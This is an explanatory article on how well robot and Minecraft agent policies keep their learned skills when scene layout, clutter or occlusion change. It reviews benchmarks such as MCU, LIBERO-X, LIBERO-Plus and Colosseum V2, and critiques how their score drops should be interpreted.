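# Robustness of learned skills in embodied agents to changes in scene layout and clutter

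## What does it mean for a learned skill to be robust to a change of scene?

A learned skill is robust to a change of scene if the agent still reaches the same goal when its surroundings differ from those it trained in. Objects may be in other places, there may be more of them, or the task may take place inside a cupboard or a furnished room. Embodied agents perceive a world and act in it through a body, such as a robot arm, a wheeled robot or a car. The body can also be virtual, so the survey *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025) includes game characters. Game characters are useful stand-ins for robots. In *MCU*, the paper that introduced the Minecraft Universe benchmark, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that game characters need control about as complex as a robot's but can be tested more safely and quickly.

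Suppose an arm has learned to lift a cup from a bare table and succeeds nineteen times in twenty. Someone then moves the cup to the far corner, puts a bottle in front of it, or shuts it in a cupboard. A person would barely slow down, but the arm may reach for the cup's old position, knock over the bottle or stop at the closed door. Early learned robot skills were even more fragile. They often covered one task on one setup, and a new camera, object or robot could mean substantial retraining, according to *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026).

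### Policies and how they learn

The learned part of such an agent is its policy, which maps what the agent observes, and any instruction, to its next action. Researchers write it as π(a | o, ℓ), the probability that the policy assigns to each possible action a given recent observations o and an instruction ℓ. In the cup example, o is a few camera images, ℓ is "pick up the cup" and a is a small movement of the gripper. The robot policy tested in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) received the last six camera images and an instruction, and returned ten numbers for the movement of the arm, gripper and base, each rounded to one of 256 steps. A Minecraft policy has the same form, with the game's picture as input and mouse and keyboard commands as output. This setup doesn't require a map of the table or a list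 of the objects on it. During training, the policy has to learn to extract from the images whatever it uses to find the cup.

In imitation learning, people or a planning program perform the task many times while a computer records the images and actions. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded action more probable for each recorded observation. Xie and colleagues had more than 115,000 human demonstrations covering 13 skills and over 100 objects, but the recordings came from only three tables in three locations, and the camera angle never changed.

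In reinforcement learning the agent acts for itself and receives a numerical reward, for instance 1 when the cup leaves the table. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim p(s_0)}\left[\mathcal{R}(s_0)\right]$$

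Here s₀ is the state of the world when an attempt begins, p(s₀) is the range of such states with their probabilities, and 𝓡(s₀) is the total reward the policy can expect from that start. The best policy π* has the highest average 𝓡(s₀). That average covers only starting states that occur in training, so a policy that lifts the cup only in those scenes scores as well as one that would lift it anywhere. Imitation has the same limitation because the demonstrations come only from recorded scenes, so a policy can rely on a shortcut, such as the cup's usual position, without penalty.

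Most current robot policies for handling objects are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires images and a written or spoken instruction as input and directly generates the robot's control commands. A model that only chooses among ready-made skills does not qualify. The usual design goes back to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model. RT-2 started as a vision-language model, which had already learned to connect pictures and words from internet data, and was then trained further on a mixture of such data and robot demonstrations. The broad first stage of training is called pretraining, and in many later VLAs it also includes demonstrations from many different robots. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that uses demonstrations of the particular tasks and robot. Zero-shot use skips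 fine-tuning, so the model runs with no further training on the test environment or its tasks. Researchers hope broad pretraining will reduce or remove the need for fine-tuning, but VLAs have typically needed substantial fine-tuning for each new robot. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that averaged just over 50% success on robots absent from its training, about double the rate of the strongest earlier VLAs.

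### A task, its starting scenes and the robustness gap

Saying that an agent fails at "the same task" in a new scene requires a definition of what makes the task the same. Zheng and colleagues define a basic task by its goal alone, so "mine stone" is one task whether the character holds a wooden pickaxe or stands in the rain. Each time a tester sets up the task, the goal comes with an initial-state distribution, which is the range of possible starting scenes and their probabilities. Each attempt starts from a scene drawn from this distribution. For the cup, the distribution might be "one cup, within ten centimetres of the table's centre, at any angle, and nothing else on the table". Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) state in *RoboPRO*, a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, that this distribution covers the position of the target and the arrangement of the obstacles.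 The arrangement in any one attempt is its layout.

With the goal fixed, one can change the distribution and see what happens to success. Write S(π, p) for the share of attempts in which policy π reaches the goal when the starting scenes come from distribution p. The robustness gap is then

$$G = S(\pi, p_{\text{train}}) - S(\pi, p_{\text{altered}})$$

Xie and colleagues call the same difference the "generalization gap". Their robot picked up the right object in 91.7% of attempts under training conditions and in 80.6% when new distractors (objects the task does not require) lay on the counter, a gap of about 11 percentage points. These rates are averages over batches of only a dozen trials, and the policy is now several generations old, so the gap is more useful as an illustration of the measure than as evidence about today's robots.

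A policy can perform badly and still have only a small gap between its success rates in the original and altered scenes. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that moves at random fails equally everywhere, so its gap is zero. Suppose one arm's success rate falls from 95% to 70% in a cluttered scene, while another's falls from 60% to 50%. The first arm has the larger gap but is better in both scenes. Someone who needs performance to stay close to what the laboratory measured might still prefer the second, and Kirk and colleagues allow for that choice. They advise always reporting the success rate in the altered scenes alongside the gap.

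The gap in success between old and altered scenes may arise because the new scenes are unfamiliar, because they are harder for anyone, or both. Li and colleagues trained three policies on equal numbers of tidy and cluttered demonstrations, and all three still did worse in clutter. Unfamiliarity with clutter in general cannot explain that drop, so some of it probably reflects the difficulty of cluttered scenes. The gap measures robustness best when a competent policy, or a person, would do about as well in the altered scenes as in the old ones.

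A policy can fail on new scenes even when they come from the same distribution as its training scenes. Procgen, a set of simple video games with program-generated levels, is designed to test for this. Researchers usually train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of levels the program can generate. If the policy does worse on the full range, it has overfitted to the training levels. Moving a cup to a part of the table where no demonstration placed it is a harder test, because the new scene comes from a different distribution.

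### Five changes of scene

"A changed scene" covers several different problems, and an agent can handle one while failing at another.

The target may move, so that the cup stands twenty centimetres further left or lies on its side. The agent must then recognise the cup in its new position and adjust its reach to match. A policy that had in effect stored a single reaching movement would miss the cup.

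Placing distractors such as a bowl, a jar and a second mug near the cup doesn't move it, so the movement that worked on the bare table would still work. The difficulty is that the agent has to pick out the right object and ignore the others. Li and colleagues call this visual clutter. A similar mug presumably makes the choice harder than a banana would. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a robustness test built on a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, first groups moved targets and added objects together as layout changes. It then tests the two separately to find out whether the policies were attending to the right objects or had merely learned where those objects usually stood.

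Whether an object is an obstacle depends on its position. A bottle at the back of the table is harmless, but the same bottle between the gripper and the cup is in the way. The agent may recognise and select the cup perfectly and still fail, because its practised movement runs through the bottle. It needs path planning to find another route to the same place. Li and colleagues produce this operational clutter by placing objects in the space that the arm sweeps through in a standard demonstration. Tall objects, such as bottles and plant pots, make up 70% of them. Ordinary success rates can hide this problem, because an attempt still counts as a success if the arm shoves the bottle aside and then lifts the cup. Li and colleagues therefore also report a stricter score, which counts only successes without unsafe contact.

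A target may also be covered or enclosed. If the cup is under a cloth or behind a cupboard door, the first camera image shows little or nothing of it. The agent has to search for it and lift the cloth or open the door before grasping it. An arm trained only on lifting cups from bare tables has no demonstration of that first step. RoboPRO includes tasks in which the robot opens a cabinet, takes an item out, closes the cabinet and puts the item on a shelf. But each task comes with its own demonstrations, so these tasks measure whether a policy can learn to fetch things from cabinets, not whether a skill learned on a table still works when the object is in a cupboard.

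The last change, a rearranged room, matters mainly for agents that move about. When furniture, walls or doors are in different places, the target may be out of sight from the starting point, and a route that worked in the old room may be blocked. The agent has to move around to search, and ideally remember where it has already looked. It also has to plan a path for its whole body, not just an arm. A Minecraft character faces a mild version of this when the bed it has to reach is inside a house instead of on open ground.

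In practice these changes occur together. If ten extra objects are put on a table, some will resemble the cup, some will block the way and one or two may hide it. Li and colleagues suspect that the lower success they found in clutter came from a combination of collisions, failed grasps and visual confusion. A single score for cluttered scenes therefore does not show which ability is missing.

### What is not a change of scene

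Robots also fail when the lighting, the camera or the wording of the instruction changes. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes by whether they alter the images the policy receives, the instruction, or the actions an expert would take. Dimmer light alters only the images, and rewording the instruction ("lift the mug, please") alters only the instruction. Moving a cup alters both the images and the correct movement. Turning the camera can look like moving the cup, because it shifts the cup within the image in much the same way, but the correct movement stays the same.

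This scheme groups harmless distractors with changes in the colour of the tablecloth, since neither affects the correct movement, and groups clutter that gets in the way with changes that do affect it. Gao and colleagues built the scheme for short tasks with one change at a time, and none of its 22 kinds of change covers a rearranged room or the search for a hidden object. Partial occlusion appears only as an example of a changed viewpoint.

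The separation matters because the effects differ so much in size. The robot that Xie and colleagues tested succeeded in 88.9% of attempts with a new background, 83.3% under new lighting, 80.6% with new distractors, 52.8% with a new table texture and 45.8% with the camera turned. The average of the five is about 70%, which is not close to any of the individual results and would be a misleading measure of robustness to clutter.

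Generalisation within a task differs from generalisation between tasks. Lifting the same cup from a crowded table is generalisation within a task, because the goal stays the same and only the starting scene changes. Pouring from the cup after learning only to lift it is generalisation between tasks. Zheng and colleagues include both kinds of variety in their benchmark, which has 3,452 basic Minecraft tasks and can set up each one in many ways. An agent could do fairly well on many tasks, each in one plain scene, but fail most of them once the scenes vary, while an agent that can lift a cup in many different scenes may be unable to do any other task.

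Researchers disagree about when a change of scene makes a new task. Gao and colleagues formally define a task to include its initial-state distribution, along with the instruction and the test for success, so moving a cup outside its usual range creates a new task. Zheng and colleagues treat this as the same task in another setting. The difference is mostly one of definition, but it affects how to interpret results, since "generalisation to new tasks" may mean a new goal in one paper and only a rearranged tabletop in another.

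## What happened when Minecraft agents were given familiar tasks in harder scenes?

The agents mostly did worse, though by very different amounts. Zheng and colleagues tested one agent on six Minecraft tasks, each in a plain scene and a harder one, and its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Its score fell most on sleeping in a bed, one of the easiest tasks. They also tested four agents on 100 tasks. All four scored lower in the harder scenes, but they were already doing badly in the plain ones.

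### How MCU sets up a scene

In Minecraft, a player explores a world made of blocks, gathers materials, makes tools, builds and fights. The game records an agent's health and possessions exactly, but MCU uses these records only for scoring, so the agent must rely on the screen image alone.

Zheng and colleagues call their basic tasks atomic tasks and modeled them on unit tests in software, which check one small part of a program separately from the rest. They collected the tasks from older benchmarks, the Minecraft wiki, the game's item data, and brainstorming with expert players and language models. Then they removed duplicates and tasks too hard for a person.

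An atomic task is only a goal, such as "mine iron ore", so GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes a scene for it. The scene is a list of game commands that can give the agent a tool, summon an animal, place ore or turn day into night. GPT-4o is told to include one or two extras that are related to the task but unnecessary. In one worked example from its instructions, for mining iron ore, the commands give the agent a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron, and place iron ore nearby. The extras are some coal ore and a wooden pickaxe, which is too weak to mine iron.

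GPT-4o then checks the scene it wrote and rewrites it if, for example, it has summoned only cows for a sheep hunt. The commands also run in the game simulator, and any error messages go back to GPT-4o for another attempt. These checks catch broken or impossible scenes but don't measure difficulty, so "hard" describes only how a scene was designed.

The simple and hard versions of a task are separate scene files with the same goal. *Quick benchmark*, a documentation page from CraftJarvis, the team behind MCU, shows that each file contains a list of starting commands and a one-line description of the task. For building a waterfall, the commands supply three buckets of water, 64 blocks each of stone and dirt, and an enchanted shovel. Hard versions add complications such as bad weather and misleading objects. They can also change things unrelated to layout. In Zheng and colleagues' example of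 a sheep hunt at different difficulty levels, the agent has a diamond sword in one version and a wooden sword in the other, and the sheep starts at a different distance.

GPT-4o also does the scoring. It first writes a checklist for the task, then marks six aspects of the performance using one in every 30 frames from a video of the attempt. The main one is task progress, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many key steps the agent completed. For building a house, these are the walls, the roof and the door. Another is action control, which is higher when the agent spends less effort on irrelevant actions. The marks agree only approximately with human ratings. They also aren't success rates. An average task progress of 0.50 could mean that half the attempts succeeded completely or that every attempt got halfway.

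### The four agents in the first experiment

VPT (BC) learned by imitation, first from YouTube videos of people playing Minecraft and then from recordings of hired players playing the early part of the game. VPT (RL) is the same agent after further training by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining diamonds. Neither takes instructions, so they do whatever their training has made likely in a given scene, and their score depends on how much of that happens to match the task.

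STEVE-1 builds on VPT and follows short written instructions. GROOT is given a reference video of someone doing a task and has to do the same task in its own surroundings. VPT dates from 2022, and GROOT and STEVE-1 from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

Zheng and colleagues used GROOT to compare performance in simple and hard scenes because they judged it the best of the four agents. When the task was sleeping in a bed in the simple scene, GROOT's task progress was 0.85, compared with 0.45 for VPT (BC), 0.25 for VPT (RL) and 0.10 for STEVE-1.

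### The bed in the house

To sleep in a Minecraft bed, a player finds the bed, goes up to it and right-clicks it. In the simple scene, GROOT started on an open plain with the bed directly in front of it and nothing else around. In the hard scene, GROOT and the bed were inside a house with other objects. The task took the same steps in both scenes. A person would find them about equally easy, so the drop in GROOT's score probably reflects its limited robustness more than the difficulty of the house.

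GROOT's task progress fell from 0.85 to 0.50. In some failed attempts it used a chest in the room instead of the bed, and in others it walked out of the house. Zheng and colleagues don't say how often it made each mistake.

Players open a chest the same way they use a bed, by going up to it and right-clicking, so GROOT's mistake with the chest was to perform the right action on the wrong object. On the empty plain, an agent could score well by going to the only object in sight and right-clicking on it, without having learned anything about beds. In the house, the same behaviour could easily lead it to a chest. GROOT may have learned this shortcut, but the results don't prove it. It might instead have learned what beds look like on grass and then failed to recognise one against an indoor wall.

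Walking out of the house is harder to explain. Perhaps the bed was out of view at the start and GROOT looked for it in the wrong direction. Searching was a weakness in another of the team's experiments, in which an agent hunting sheep never learned to look behind itself. Alternatively, GROOT may have seen the bed and ignored it. The published description of the scene doesn't give the bed's position relative to the agent, so we can't tell which explanation is more likely.

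Some of the fall could also come from the way GROOT receives its goal, even if its skill at using beds was fine. Zheng and colleagues chose one reference video per task, recorded in one setting. If the video showed someone using a bed on a plain and GROOT was then placed in a house, it had to infer that the task involved the bed, not the grass. An agent given the written instruction "sleep in bed" wouldn't have this problem.

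The hard scene changed several things at once, any of which could have caused the failures. It added other objects, put walls around the agent, changed the background and perhaps moved the bed from its place straight ahead. Putting a chest next to the bed on the plain would have tested whether GROOT confuses the two, and putting the bed in an otherwise empty house would have tested the effect of being indoors. Without scenes like these, the experiment shows that GROOT's skill depended on the surroundings, but not which part of them mattered.

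Zheng and colleagues conclude that GROOT had not learned the skill robustly, and they add that nobody had reported this problem in Minecraft agents before. That seems fair. But on the project's web page they go too far when they write that agents' success rates "decrease drastically" on more complex tasks or after slight changes to the environment. Even in the house, GROOT scored slightly higher than any of the other three agents did with the bed in front of them on open ground. The page introduces the claim with a larger run of 90 atomic tasks and 60 combined ones, but all the atomic tasks were in hard mode and all the combined ones in simple mode, so the run cannot show how much an agent's success rate falls when the same task is set in a harder scene.

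### The other five tasks

GROOT's task progress on all six tasks was as follows.

| Task | Simple mode | Hard mode | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sleep in bed | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| Combat skeletons | 0.56 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Build a Nether portal | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Craft a cake | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.60 | +0.04 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.14 |

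The bed and skeleton tasks account for about three-quarters of the total fall. Without the bed task, the average fall would be 0.09. Three of the six tasks changed by 0.05 or less, and with roughly ten attempts per task in hard mode, differences that small could easily be luck. The improvement at mining iron ore could easily be luck too, although action control on that task also rose, from 0.44 to 0.55, while it fell on the other five.

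GROOT's score against skeletons fell by 0.26 in the harder scene, the second-largest fall of the six tasks and nearly half its score in the simple scene. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly list skeletons alongside iron ore and cake as tasks on which GROOT stayed relatively stable. Perhaps they meant the pumpkin, which would fit the description. These results give no reason to think that fighting skeletons is a robust skill.

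MCU also suggests that harder scenes may hurt building, tool use and crafting more than other kinds of task. The six tasks don't support this very well. The score for crafting a cake barely changed. Sleeping in a bed and carving a pumpkin both count as tool use, yet the bed score fell by 0.35 and the pumpkin score by 0.05. The pumpkin score started at only 0.20, so it had little room to fall, which may explain the difference better than the category does.

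The number of attempts is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues report ten random starts per mode, but all six simple-mode scores are identical to those in their main experiment, for which they report thirty. The simple-mode scores may therefore come from three times as many attempts as the hard-mode scores.

Some of the drops in performance may also come from the difficulty of the hard scene itself. In the hard skeleton fight, for example, there might have been more skeletons, or the agent might have had a worse weapon. Zheng and colleagues recorded people playing MCU tasks but don't report how people scored in the two modes.

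### MCU-Turbo: more tasks and more agents

That test covered only six tasks and one agent. The same paper introduces MCU-Turbo, a standard set of 100 tasks for comparing agents. Each task has a simple and a hard version. Eighty are atomic tasks from ten categories, and the other twenty are compositional tasks, which combine several goals or make the agent start without tools.

Zheng and colleagues didn't test GROOT on MCU-Turbo. They had left it out of their 150-task run because recording a reference video for every task was impractical, and the same reason probably applies here. JARVIS-VLA, a VLA from 2025, replaces it as the fourth agent. The scores below again measure task progress, now given as percentages.

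| Agent | Simple mode | Hard mode | Fall in points | Share of simple score lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STEVE-1 | 31.4% | 23.1% | 8.3 | 26% |
| VPT (BC) | 29.1% | 23.0% | 6.1 | 21% |
| VPT (RL) | 25.9% | 21.0% | 4.9 | 19% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 25.6% | 20.9% | 4.7 | 18% |

All four agents, including the newest, lost between about a fifth and a quarter of their scores in hard mode. These scores are averages over 100 tasks, so they are better evidence of a general decline than the six-task experiment is. JARVIS-VLA had the smallest fall, but it also had the lowest score in both modes, so its small fall is weak evidence of robustness.

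The most striking result is that the best agent averaged less than a third of full marks even in plain scenes, where it had the necessary tools in hand for most tasks. On many of these tasks, agents probably failed in both the plain and the harder scenes.

The two VPT agents make this clearer, since they receive no task instructions. In simple mode, VPT (BC) scored 29.1% by playing Minecraft as it had learned to, and STEVE-1, which was given a written instruction, scored only 2.3 points more. In hard mode the difference was 0.1 points. The agents were also trained differently, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the instruction. But they suggest that much of the score in MCU-Turbo comes from things an agent would have done anyway, such as walking around and hitting blocks. GROOT's performance on the bed task is a better test of robustness, because GROOT could clearly do that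 task on the plain.

Scores for error recognition, the ability to notice and correct a mistake, fell even more steeply. STEVE-1 went from 13.1% to 6.9%, VPT (BC) went from 11.8% to 6.2%, and the other two lost more than 40% of their scores. This ability matters in cluttered scenes, where there are more ways to go wrong. For example, a player who opens a chest by accident loses about a second if they notice and move on to the bed.

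But the choice of task can matter more than the choice of scene. STEVE-1 scored 38.4% on tasks whose success a program can check, such as obtaining a particular item, and 22.6% on creative tasks. This 15.8-point gap is almost twice its drop from simple to hard scenes.

### Have newer agents done better?

Newer Minecraft agents are more capable, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of MCU's simple and hard modes for any agent later than JARVIS-VLA, so it is unknown whether the best agents of 2026 would still open the chest. Several tests have changed the scene in other ways.

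The most relevant study is *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025). Its agent receives its goal as a picture of the scene from a different viewpoint, with the target outlined. The agent has to compare that picture with what it can see, work out where the target is and go there. It learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 tasks. A program generated these tasks by picking a random place in the world, putting objects there, and varying the target, the camera angle and the starting distance.

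During this training, average success rose from 7% to 28%, and success at shooting animals with a bow rose from under 1% to 28%. Cai and colleagues also compared the finished agent with earlier ones, including GROOT and STEVE-1, on three groups of tasks. In the hardest group, where the target was out of sight at the start, their agent succeeded in 48% of attempts. Most of the earlier agents succeeded only in the two easier groups.

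Finding a target that is out of sight is a skill GROOT might have needed in the house, but the two tests differ in important ways. Cai and colleagues' agent is given a picture that shows landmarks around the target, which help it know where to look. The generated scenes vary mainly in terrain, distance and viewpoint, so they don't test whether the agent can pick out a bed in a furnished room. The 7% and 28% also come from the tasks the agent was training on, so they measure how well it learned to handle that range of scenes, not how well it would handle new kinds. Even with a 48% success rate, the agent failed more than half the time.

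Cai and colleagues also applied their reinforcement learning to STEVE-1, but its success stayed near zero. They attribute this to language, because a phrase such as "the oak tree" gives an agent little help when the tree is distant or hidden. So how an agent receives its goal affects how well it performs in a new scene, as may also have been true for GROOT.

*OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same team as JARVIS-VLA, describes another approach, in which the agent writes down an intermediate step before it moves. The step can name an object and its position in the picture, for example "approach the sheep at this point". The agent then chooses the key presses and mouse movements to carry it out. Wang and colleagues argue that this separates what to act on from where it is, so the same movement skill can work on many objects. In the house, an agent of this kind could name the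 bed before walking anywhere, and a researcher could see whether it had picked the chest by mistake. Wang and colleagues report higher overall success than earlier specialised agents on a benchmark of more than 800 tasks, but this doesn't show how far an agent's success falls when the scene of one task changes.

Some newer results on "hard" tasks aren't comparable to results from MCU's hard mode. *MineEvolve* (2026) reports "easy" and "hard" averages on 70 tasks taken from MCU. The easy group covers wood, stone and gold, and the hard group covers iron, redstone, diamonds and armour. The hard tasks are hard because the agent must complete more steps first, such as finding materials and making better tools. The agent also receives its position, health and possessions as data, which MCU doesn't allow. A high score on the hard group is evidence of good planning, but little evidence that the agent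 can find a bed indoors.

*EviCraft* (2026) lets agents use general knowledge of the game, such as recipes and the depth at which ores occur, but not facts about the particular worlds in the test. This rule would help any test of robustness because it prevents an agent from succeeding with a memorised map. In the survival task, the agent starts with nothing and has the equivalent of an hour of play to reach as many of 22 milestones as it can. The total depends on many skills, so a low score wouldn't show which of them had failed in an unfamiliar place.

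*MineExplorer* (2026) objects more broadly that Minecraft benchmarks depend on knowledge specific to Minecraft and so lose touch with the real world. This is a reasonable worry about building Nether portals, but it applies much less to the bed task, because a household robot would also have to tell a bed from a chest and stay in the room.

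## How can a test scene be made harder so that failure is informative?

A failure is most informative when the tester has changed only one thing and knows that the task is still possible. MCU's house scene added objects, walls and an indoor background together, so any of them could have stopped GROOT from using the bed. But real rooms rarely change one thing at a time, and a test that never combines changes could miss how they interact. Benchmark designers balance these concerns differently, so the same drop in score means different things on different benchmarks.

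### Several changes at once

Knowing that a robot fails when several things in the scene change at once may be enough for someone deciding whether to put it in a kitchen, but it is little help to an engineer deciding whether the next thousand demonstrations should include more objects, more backgrounds or more positions.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) bundles changes on a larger scale than MCU does in any one scene. Twelve of its simulated tasks for a two-armed robot vary the background, lighting, clutter and target object. Up to 25 extra objects lie on the table, compared with at most 10 in RoboTwin 2.0, an earlier benchmark. The demonstrations of these tasks come from standard scenes, but the training data also include 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place movements in randomised scenes. A policy tested on these tasks has therefore been trained with some clutter, though not on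 the task in question. If it fails, any of the four changes could still be the cause.

### One change at a time

THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 tasks for one simulated arm, mostly tested changes one at a time. Its simulator ran attempts one after another, which limited how many a researcher could run. Its successor, *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), has 28 tasks for one or two arms and runs many attempts in parallel.

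Morgan and colleagues trained each of two policies on 100 demonstrations per task in unaltered scenes. ACT is a small model that learned from these demonstrations alone, while π0.5 is a VLA with broad pretraining on images and text from the web. The researchers then ran 200 attempts at each task under each of 19 conditions. Eleven conditions change the scene's appearance, including one that adds distractors. Four change the instruction, three change the size or starting pose of the objects, and the last combines all the changes.

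Randomising the starting poses was one of the most damaging changes to the scene. ACT's success rate fell by 21.8% with one arm and 40.9% with two, while π0.5's fell by 12.9% and 51.4%. These appear to be relative drops, since π0.5 originally averaged only 12.6% on the two-armed tasks and could not have lost 51 percentage points. Nothing else in the scene had changed, so the new poses must have caused the drops. The difference between one arm and two is harder to explain because both the tasks and the form of control differ. The single-arm policies command the gripper's position, while the two-arm policies command joint angles.

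The published averages are less useful for distractors. ACT lost an average of about 29% in both set-ups across all eleven visual changes, and π0.5 lost 8% and 10%, but one of those changes could have had a large effect that the average doesn't show.

Testing changes separately also reveals when a change meant to make a scene harder doesn't. Enlarging the object that the robot handles made no difference or even helped, because a big banana is easier to scoop up than a small one. If the changes had been tested together, that benefit would have offset some of the drop in performance caused by the others.

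A small drop in success can mean that an agent doesn't use the input that was changed, rather than that it is robust. ACT lost less than 1% of its success when the instruction was reworded, and almost nothing when the instruction was removed. Morgan and colleagues suspect that it ignores language. The same could happen with a change to the scene. Adding a bottle at the back of the table won't affect an arm that repeats a stored movement, because the arm doesn't respond to what is on the table.

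A small drop in success may also mean that the policy rarely succeeded before the scene was changed. Average success in the unaltered scenes ranged from 12.6% to 44.5%, so Morgan and colleagues excluded from their averages any task on which a policy started below 10%. This is sensible, but the averages then cover only tasks that a policy could already do some of the time.

### Levels of difficulty

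Another design adds changes cumulatively. The benchmark in *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has five levels, and each keeps the changes from the levels below it. Level 1 shifts objects slightly, and level 2 shifts them further. At level 3, objects swap places, including the target and a distractor, and irrelevant objects appear. Level 4 changes colours, textures and sizes, and adds look-alikes and unfamiliar targets. Level 5 rewords the instruction. Wang and colleagues trained five VLAs on 2,520 demonstrations from 100 scenes and measured their success rates.

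| Level | Average | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.5 | X-VLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 39.4% | 65.2% | 43.3% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 36.0% | 18.7% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 24.1% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 18.0% | 9.7% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% |

The largest drop, 12.7 points on average, came at level 3. Level 2 had already moved the objects further from their training positions, so the extra loss must come from the new arrangement, the added objects or both. Swapping the target with a distractor is especially likely to mislead a policy that has learned where the target usually stands, because the wrong object is now there. But since level 3 also adds objects, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the swap.

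The order of the levels also affects how harmful each change looks. Rewording the instruction lowered success by only 3.3 percentage points, which Wang and colleagues call modest, but success was already down to 11.5%, so this was a relative drop of 28%. The larger shifts at level 2 lowered success by 9.8 points, or 25% of the level 1 rate. Rewording might look much more harmful if it came first.

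Even within a level, the average success rate can hide large differences. At level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 24.1% of attempts overall, but in 28.9% with look-alike objects and 7.2% with targets of an unfamiliar kind. Wang and colleagues reported these two rates separately, which makes the result far more useful than the overall figure.

The time limit was also tight, at 1.1 times the average time a person took to control the robot through the task. Success rose when the limit was relaxed and levelled off beyond 1.3 times that average. Some of the recorded failures were therefore slow attempts that might have worked with more time, and a policy that hesitates in an unfamiliar layout would run out of time more often.

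LIBERO-Plus also has five levels, but they are based on model results instead of scene design. Fei and colleagues ran four VLAs on every altered task, then put tasks that all four completed in level 1 and tasks that none completed in level 5. This is a reasonable way to sort tasks for future models, but the decline in those four models' success from level to level is uninformative because it follows from how the levels were defined. The levels don't correspond to particular features of the scene, so a new model's failure at level 4 doesn't show whether the target had moved further or the table was more crowded. Fei and colleagues also removed tasks that all or most of their baseline models had solved, to leave room for improvement. The scores therefore measure performance on selected difficult scenes, not how often a robot would fail if someone rearranged a table at random.

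### When do two changes compound?

If moving the cup and dimming the light each lower success, doing both will probably lower it further. The combination is interesting when it lowers success more than expected from the separate results. Fei and colleagues propose a way to measure this.

Write s₀₀ for the success rate in the plain scene, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates under each change alone, and s₁₁ for the rate under both. Imagine equal numbers of attempts under these four conditions, then keep only the successful ones. Let A be the event that an attempt had the first change, and B the event that it had the second. The measure is the covariance of the two changes among these successes:

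$$\Delta = P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{success}) - P(A \mid \text{success})\,P(B \mid \text{success})$$

Substituting the success rates and simplifying gives

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

Δ is zero when the effects of the two changes multiply. Suppose an arm succeeds in 0.9 of attempts in the plain scene and 0.6 under either change alone, so each change reduces its success rate to two-thirds of what it was. If the effects multiply, the success rate under both changes should be 0.9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.4. The four rates add up to 2.5. Among the successes, the share with both changes is 0.4/2.5 = 0.16, and the share with each change is (0.6 + 0.4)/2.5 = 0.4. The product of the shares with each change is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which equals the share with both, so Δ is 0.

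Replacing the 0.4 with 0.2 makes the rates add up to 2.3. The share with both changes is then 0.087 and the share with each change is 0.348, so Δ is 0.087 − 0.121, or about −0.034. A negative value means the two changes compound.

Fei and colleagues applied six kinds of change to OpenVLA-OFT, which is also in the table above but was trained differently there. They tested all 15 pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts per condition. The measure was negative for every pair, and a chi-squared test gave a p-value below 0.05 for 12 of them.

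Changing the layout and adding image noise together lowered success more than their separate effects predict. The policy succeeded in 97.1% of attempts in plain scenes and about 72% under either change alone. If each change cut success by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate under both would be about 53%, but it was 44.6%. The same calculation predicts about 42% for a new layout combined with a new camera position, and the actual rate was 36.0%. For layout and lighting, it predicts 61% and the actual rate was 57.2%, a difference that wasn't significant in the study's test.

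These results suggest that testing changes one at a time and multiplying their effects overestimates performance in a scene where several things have changed. Fei and colleagues go further and conclude that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable". That is a lot to infer from one policy, and it depends on how the losses are expected to combine. One could reasonably expect them to add instead. The new layout lowered the policy's score by 25 points and the new camera position lowered it by 40, so adding the losses predicts 32% under both changes. The policy managed 36.0%, so the two changes together did slightly less harm than addition predicts.

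### Is the harder scene still solvable?

A failure means little if the test scene made the task impossible. A program that scatters objects around a target will sometimes do this by wedging the target against a wall or putting it beyond the arm's reach.

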